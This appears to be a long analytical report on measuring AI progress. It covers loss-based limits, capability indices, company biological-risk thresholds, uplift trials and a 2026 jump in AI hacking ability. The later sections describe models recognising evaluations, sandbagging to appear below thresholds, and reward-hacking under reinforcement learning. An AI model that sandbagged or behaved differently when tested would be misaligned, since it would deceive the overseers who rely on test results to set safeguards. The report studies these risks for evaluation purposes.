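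This lets researchers score a model from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. They still have to choose a zero and a unit. The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so if A and B were those two models, one unit in the example would become 20 points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 is not "15% better" than 130, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

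Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's method for its own index, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders cannot recalculate its scores, which are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised Pachocki for releasing data that companies rarely share, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

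One is that loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. The best score on the public ECI has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so if a point means about the same on both indices, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added almost a year's progress that was not reflected in the loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

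The release of o1 and o3 weakens the case for a limit based on pretraining loss alone. If companies had agreed in 2023 never to go far below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could have released both models without breaking the agreement.

The second drawback is that a company can change its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. To cheat a limit, it would make the loss look higher than it should. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. More subtly, a company could train a model to put a tenth of its probability on a meaningless token and have the software delete that token during use. The model's answers would hardly change, but its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, enough to undo eight months of decline even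 at the fast pace of 2026.

An inspector with full access to the model would spot this trick but might miss a more sophisticated one. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages the score, but a binding limit would give companies a reason to sabotage it.

Loss can also mislead without any cheating, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200, the one that splits it into 1,300 tokens has a loss per token of 0.92, while the one that splits it into 1,700 has a loss of 0.71, almost inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to a limit. Dividing by the number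 of characters instead of tokens fixes this. Each company also measured its loss on its own code, which is why Kaplan would compare only the slopes of the two curves.

Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This worry is reasonable, because a model that learns from rewards can learn to cheat whenever cheating scores well. Pachocki himself wants limits because the methods for catching such behaviour are getting weaker.

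Kaplan would replace the single number with measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer to the dangers that both companies describe, but they are much harder to measure, and a company could dispute an unwelcome result more easily than it could dispute a pretraining loss. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" alongside perplexity, which narrows the disagreement.

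Loss and the index sometimes move together. Anthropic's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it has not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and an index score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Nobody outside the company could have known this from public tests, so a limit on either measure would depend on companies reporting on their unreleased models, or on inspectors who can measure them.

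### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov, of the research group Aether, estimated how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula using only this loss and the release date predicted the models' ECI scores well (*R*² = 0.90).

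At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best open-weight models overall rose by 13.3. Progress outside pretraining was therefore about 52% as fast as overall progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's use of code distorted its curve.

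If the same held for the leading companies, stopping all progress in pretraining would roughly halve the speed of AI development. Ivanov thinks that might still be worth doing, but is unsure how well the result transfers. Companies under a limit would move staff and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could make progress faster than the estimate, or slower if reinforcement learning gives diminishing returns on a pretrained model that no longer improves.

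OpenAI's record suggests that the estimate may be too low. The pretraining loss of its models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the best ECI scores began to rise faster. But this was a special case because reasoning models were a new idea that companies could apply to existing pretrained models. Companies may not find another idea as important when they need one.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that a limit on finished models does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. They could save these up, and if the limit rose or someone outside the agreement stole the algorithms, the next models would improve in one large jump. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the computing power that companies may use, or make them wait before deploying new models. A limit on computing power has the weakness that McCandlish's figures illustrate, but it slows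 research as well as training.

### Which is better, and by how much

Both loss and the ECI can usually show which of two models is better at what they measure, but it is much less clear that they can show by how much. Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps on METR's chart are not always equal steps in difficulty.

The steps on a loss scale may be unequal too, even though loss resembles a physical quantity. Text is partly random, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss, and nobody has measured this minimum. If it were 0.60 on OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 would remove 7% of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. If it were 0.30, the figures would be 3% and 5%. The later fall is larger by this standard, but how much larger depends on the unknown minimum. How much either fall would change what a model can do is also unknown.

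The size of a step on the ECI depends on *σ*, the curve that converts scores into capability. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 50%, 73% and 88% on a test. In raw percentages, progress slows from 23 points to 15. The usual *σ* puts the models at 0, 1 and 2, so progress is steady. A curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which treats very high and very low scores as more extreme, fits the same results but puts the models at 0, 0.9 and 2.5, so progress almost doubles in speed.

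The problem is less severe when an index combines many tests, because most models then score near the middle on some of them, where the curves differ least. But the method still assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Researchers write new tests to distinguish between current models, and many of these tests cover mathematics and programming. If models improve fastest in those subjects, an index built mostly from such tests will rise faster even when the pace of progress in other subjects has not changed.

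### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up less, by 40%, beginning in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the claim more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each predicted the results of models from the following six months. It did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and an index of mathematics tests.

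On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data do not establish the exact growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

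The problem of units weakens this finding less than it might seem to. Let *y*(*t*) be a model's score at time *t*, and let *f* be any smooth function that converts it to another scale. By the chain rule, the slope on the new scale is *f*′(*y*) × *y*′(*t*). If the pace changes suddenly, *f*′(*y*) is the same just before and just after, so the slope changes by the same factor on both scales. A gradual acceleration, by contrast, can appear or vanish with a change of scale. Epoch's evidence for a break around 2024 is therefore stronger than its evidence for any particular curve since then, though real data are too sparse to measure slopes right at the break.

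In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but METR found no matching change in the trend of the ECI or of an index of its own. A change of units could hide part of such a large acceleration but is unlikely to hide all of it, so loss and the indices probably measure partly different things. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggested in a research note of 5 December that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. A model can gain a lot on benchmarks by using that text better while its loss stays the same. METR hypothesizes that OpenAI improved mainly in this way until 2025 and mainly in pretraining since then.

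Combining companies' scores can also make one change look like several. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI by developer. OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the overall record followed whichever was ahead. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's index since that month. This might then reflect Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning.

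A single limit doesn't require these distances, because inspectors only have to decide whether a model is above or below it. Pachocki's plan calls for a series of limits, and the companies would have to decide how far apart to set them. Equal steps in loss could allow small gains in ability at one stage and very large ones at the next. Until someone can predict which abilities appear at which loss, it would be safer to test models at each limit before choosing the next.

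## Biological-risk thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies can test a model directly for a dangerous ability instead of inferring it from compute or pretraining loss. The leading AI companies set out if-then commitments based on these tests in documents called safety frameworks. Each company names a harm and sets a capability threshold, which is the ability that would make that harm much more likely. It then tests its models for that ability and commits to having safeguards ready before a model reaches the threshold.

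OpenAI designed its framework for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and biological weapons are a central case. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help. Classifiers, for example, are separate programs that detect and block such requests. Other safeguards protect the model's files from theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards against misuse.

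Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level to leave time for preparing safeguards. These thresholds should flag any model whose successors might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

### Three sets of thresholds

The table summarises the biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three also cover chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover nuclear and radiological weapons.

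| Company and version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model replaces the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse |
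| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work through connected equipment |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Tracked": the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | "Critical": the model helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

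The columns do not match exactly. Google DeepMind's two levels involve the same kind of attacker but different amounts of harm, while the other companies' higher thresholds involve experts and new weapons. Google DeepMind's "Critical" is therefore closer to OpenAI's "High" than to OpenAI's "Critical".

Each company must also choose a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its higher threshold. A fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the last, no single release would look alarming, but ten releases would add 20 points.

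The companies make different commitments for models that reach a threshold. OpenAI will not release a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it will halt development of a "Critical" one until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires internal approval before an outside release, but it can consider whether competitors already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards.

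Anthropic's commitments have become weaker. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The concern is reasonable, but the change means that Anthropic will not necessarily pause if it reaches the higher threshold.

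The thresholds also change. Anthropic's July policy is the ninth version since September 2023, and the company had revised its threshold for new weapons only in May. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too. A forecast that a model will cross a company's threshold by some date therefore needs to specify which version of the threshold it means.

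### Measuring uplift

These thresholds depend on uplift, the difference a model makes to someone's chance of success. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the success rate without the model and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate with it, uplift is *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>. Many studies instead report the ratio *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub>, which can give a very different impression, as these invented results show:

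| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| Easier | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

The ratio is twice as large for the hard task, but for every 100 people who try, AI helps 20 more succeed at the easier task and 4 more at the hard one.

The difference is more useful for estimating risk. If *N* people attempt an attack and each success causes harm *H*, the model increases expected harm by *N*(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)*H*. A small difference can matter when *H* is very large. The model might also increase *N* by making success seem more likely, an effect that an experiment with recruited volunteers cannot measure.

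None of the three companies gives a number for how much uplift is too much. The word "uplift" is also imprecise. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term because the word doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity measured, or the direction of the effect.

Uplift also differs between people acting alone, organised groups and states, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting it separately for each. States may gain little in relative terms because they are already capable, but a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more in absolute terms. The paper also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials.

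### May and July 2025

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, it released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting them against opportunistic theft. That month it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3, which is intended to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under ASL-2.

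Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without having found that the model was over the threshold. The company wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy required the safeguards unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer show this for Opus 4.

Part of the evidence came from trials in which novices worked on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta et al., 2026) lists an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Such figures are uncertain because uplift studies can be small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports that earlier ones had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

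According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the new safeguards, but the company began putting them in place because it expected a later model to need them.

On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by removing protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was many users getting around the safeguards, and that a trick that defeated the classifiers was more likely to cause this than theft. The argument is plausible, but a company bound by an outside rule could not have changed the requirement on its own.

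OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* classed the system as "High" in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The next month, OpenAI used nearly the same words for its GPT-5 reasoning model.

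*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, points out that ChatGPT Agent performed much like OpenAI's earlier model o3 on the company's dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI had not classified o3 as "High", so ChatGPT Agent's "High" classification seems to reflect a change in OpenAI's judgement, or in how people could use the system, more than a jump in test scores.

When a company applies safeguards depends on its tests as well as its models. Suppose a model's dangerous ability is 10 on some scale in January and rises by two points a month, and the threshold is 30. The model reaches the threshold in November, but the company acts as soon as its test can no longer rule out that the model has reached it, which may be earlier.

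| Quality of the test | When the company acts |
|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | November |
| Accurate to within 4 points | September |
| Accurate to within 10 points | June |
| Accurate to within 4 points, after a hidden error that makes every result 12 points too low | March of the next year |

An imprecise test makes a company act too early if the company knows how imprecise it is, but a test that underestimates the model without anyone noticing makes it act too late. May 2025 is therefore when one company no longer had enough evidence to be confident that its model couldn't help novices make weapons, rather than when AI became able to help them.

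Outsiders have limited ways to check such a judgement. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of that company's framework, finds it improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with little external accountability. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, but its policy automatically requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this requirement, though the trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review.

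### Expert answers and novice hands

Much of the concern about biology came from tests on which models outscored specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading reasoning model in the original 2025 study outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

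Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones. The version Zhang and colleagues used had 4 to 10 statements per question, so random guessing would get a question completely right between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues.

Low scores on tests of this kind can still be better than an expert's. On a related test about human pathogens, 31% was enough to beat the median expert, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report's results for a new version of the virology test, released in July 2026, cover only the 107 of 279 questions that do not require images, so they cannot be treated as scores on the full test.

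Zhang and colleagues also tested whether novices could benefit from this knowledge. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI group also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

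*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less dramatic result from the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that represented parts of a virology project. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

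The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, which is easily explained by chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. A combined analysis, which the team planned only after seeing the results, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

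This does not show that the models were safe. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial's range for a typical task also includes the ratio of 2.53 that Gupta and colleagues list for Opus 4, although that ratio comes from a different kind of task.

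Both studies used models from about the same period, so better AI cannot explain the difference between them. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions. They know which details matter and use the right technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong answers in the most technical part of the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their study, where models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

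A lack of manual skill, rather than of information, may also have held the novices back. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Suppose that, given eight weeks, 80% of people with the internet and all of those with AI can find a workable plan, but only 7% of people with a plan have the manual skill to carry it out. The success rates would then be 5.6% and 7%, even if AI users had done far better on a timed written test. In the real trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video demonstrates manual techniques.

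More practice with AI might have helped. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. But people who used AI more did no better on the cell-growing task, so greater use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The trial is especially relevant to the ASL-3 decision because participants could use Opus 4, and the companies had switched off their safety classifiers for the study. But its results appeared in February 2026, about nine months after Opus 4's release. Waiting for such evidence would have left the model without the stricter safeguards, and the trial was too small to settle the question. Anthropic's precaution was therefore reasonable even if Opus 4 offers novices little practical help.

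The findings are also specific to the models of mid-2025. A real project would be harder than the trial because it would also require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but newer models and better tools would make it easier. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### When a model recognises the test

All these thresholds assume that a model's performance in testing reflects what it can do elsewhere, which is becoming less certain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it breaks rules when it has the chance.

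Whether the model can tell tests from real use also depends on how often it suspects a test in ordinary conversations, which the 96% figure does not measure. If that rate were 90%, the model would barely distinguish the two. If it were only 2%, the model could behave well in nearly every test and differently in nearly all real use.

Recognising a test also matters less when the test measures ability than when it measures behaviour. A model cannot give correct answers it does not know, so a high score is still good evidence of ability. But a model could deliberately do worse than it is able to, which is called "sandbagging". This is a particular problem for a rule like Anthropic's, because the company relies on low scores to show that a model is far below a threshold. Sandbagging would create the hidden error that made the company in the example act four months too late.

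OpenAI's answer to sandbagging is to use testing methods that overcome it or, failing that, to assume the highest ability consistent with the results it trusts. That is sensible, but someone first has to notice that the model is holding back. One possible sign is a biology score far below the one expected from the model's other test results. The statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index can produce such estimates. A low score could also have an innocent cause, such as a developer removing sensitive biology from the training data.

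Trials with people are another way to check whether a model is hiding its ability. Participants in the laboratory trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day about real work, so the conversations probably resembled ordinary use more than an exam does. A model could hide its ability there only by giving poor help for many weeks without anyone noticing. But such trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release.

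Google DeepMind treats the ability to recognise and evade oversight as a separate risk. Once it can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control in this way, it carries out regular reviews, which also cover risky uses inside the company. OpenAI is working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments that combine several kinds of evidence. It acknowledges in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

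Sandbagging now matters more for the higher biological thresholds than for the lower ones, because companies already apply the lower thresholds' safeguards to their strongest models. At the higher thresholds, a company could still conclude from low scores that a model cannot help experts develop new weapons. No one could safely run a realistic trial of that ability, so companies will have to rely more on written tests and partial tasks, which a model may recognise as tests.

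## The jump in hacking ability in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tests of the model showed this dangerous ability directly, whereas companies had tightened their safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out a danger.

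Anthropic offered the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other partners, and more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised them up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models spread. In October it replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

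### What the model could do

An attack on software has two main technical steps. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, such as a line of code that lets outside data overwrite the computer's memory. The attacker then writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own commands.

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

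That comparison overstates the danger to ordinary Firefox users. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do. Nearly every successful run also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

The model also made attacks cheaper and easier to start. It found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that led to this discovery cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

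The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result does not show that the model could attack a well-defended company.

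### Epoch AI's review

Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a person who said the model could find more flaws with a weaker prompt, whereas earlier models needed detailed instructions. On this account, the main change was that users needed less skill.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) assessed the public evidence on the two steps separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

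Several early comparisons had found the two models about equal. According to Epoch AI, this was because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and because several benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the difference between the models. Newer and harder tests showed a large gap.

The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear, because no unsaturated benchmark measured this skill. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

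The code library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AIs were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that the library had few flaws left. Elsewhere, users reported fewer false alarms than with older models, partly because Mythos Preview could test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

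A jump in the ability to exploit software flaws can be dangerous even if the ability to find them hardly improves. Suppose an attacker examines 100 programs, finds a usable flaw in 60 and can exploit 1% of those flaws. The attacker can expect 0.6 working attacks. Finding a usable flaw in every program would raise this only to 1, but raising the exploitation rate to 50% would raise it to 30. Writing exploits was the weak step before April, so progress there had the greatest effect.

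### Vulnerabilities since April

The number of known flaws kept rising after Epoch AI's review. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and also attributes the volume to language models (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026).

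The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% while the total doubled, so attackers exploited about twice as many flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 700. If defenders had only been uncovering obscure flaws that nobody would have used, the share should have fallen. The share may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn. The figures do not show how many of the attacks involved AI.

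Fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. The number of recorded vulnerabilities is therefore a late and ambiguous measure of AI's hacking ability. It rises when models improve but also when defenders spend more, and a high number can mean either that software is becoming safer or that attackers have more published flaws to choose from.

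### What the measures had shown before April

Several kinds of evidence were available by March 2026, some of it specifically about hacking. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks and found that the best models of July 2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, with the horizon doubling about every five months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the horizon at over an hour by mid-2025, with a doubling time of roughly eight months.

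Extending both trends by nine months gives about 21 minutes for April 2026 using Peters' figures and a little over two hours using AISI's. The starting points differ tenfold because the tasks and test conditions were different, so both levels are poor guides to what a real attacker could do.

AISI's report found that the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, and in 2025 one had completed an expert-level task for the first time. They still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found the same weakness in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which did well on single tasks but finished none of the end-to-end attack scenarios.

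Other testers were more alarmed. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) described a January experiment in which AI agents built over 40 exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios. Heelan advised people to assume that a group's hacking would soon depend on how much AI it could run, not on how many hackers it employed.

The most specific warning came on 6 March, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks but could rarely exploit them. The team, mostly at Anthropic, thought the gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was unlikely to last long and urged developers to use the time to secure their software. Mythos Preview closed the gap a month later.

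The table sets this evidence beside the broader measures.

| Measure | Evidence published before April 2026 | What it suggested about hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Parity forecasts | In a 2023 survey, an even chance of human-level AI by 2047, and of AI finding and fixing a flaw in widely used software by about 2033 | No urgency |
| General time horizons | About 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, after doubling every four to seven months | Fast progress on long software tasks, but no date for dangerous hacking |
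| Hacking time horizons | 6 minutes in July 2025 (Peters); over an hour by mid-2025 (AISI) | Tasks of about 20 minutes, or two hours, by April |
| Capability indices | Epoch AI's general index rising almost twice as fast since 2024 | Faster progress overall |
| Economic value | 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index; 74% wins or ties on GDPval | Very little, since neither was designed to test hacking |
| Training compute | Legal thresholds of 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Which models to examine, but not what they could do |
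| Dedicated hacking tests | Half of apprentice tasks and some expert tasks completed (AISI); many flaws found but only two exploited (Ben Asher and colleagues) | Strong finding, weak exploitation, and a gap likely to close |

The dedicated tests came closest to giving a warning, but a rule based only on their scores would have failed, because two exploits in several hundred attempts would have looked safe in March. The warning came from people who considered how quickly the scores were changing.

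Very low scores are a poor guide to how far a model is from gaining an ability. On the logistic scale that capability indices use, a model 9 units below a test's difficulty scores about 0.01%, one 5 units below scores 0.7%, and one 1 unit below scores 27%. Both improvements are four units, but testers would hardly notice the first and would call the second a leap. This effect may explain part of the apparent jump by Mythos Preview, which completed 29.2% of runs on the scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex could not finish. It cannot explain the whole change, because Epoch AI's index is designed to correct for it and still put Mythos Preview seven months ahead.

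Some useful evidence was not yet public. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* disclosed in May that the institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 in February. The older figure implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the newer one 5.9-fold. An outsider relying on the December report would therefore have expected much less progress than the government did. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

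The institute's own test was also becoming too easy for the models. Mythos Preview solved its six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text the model could produce. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

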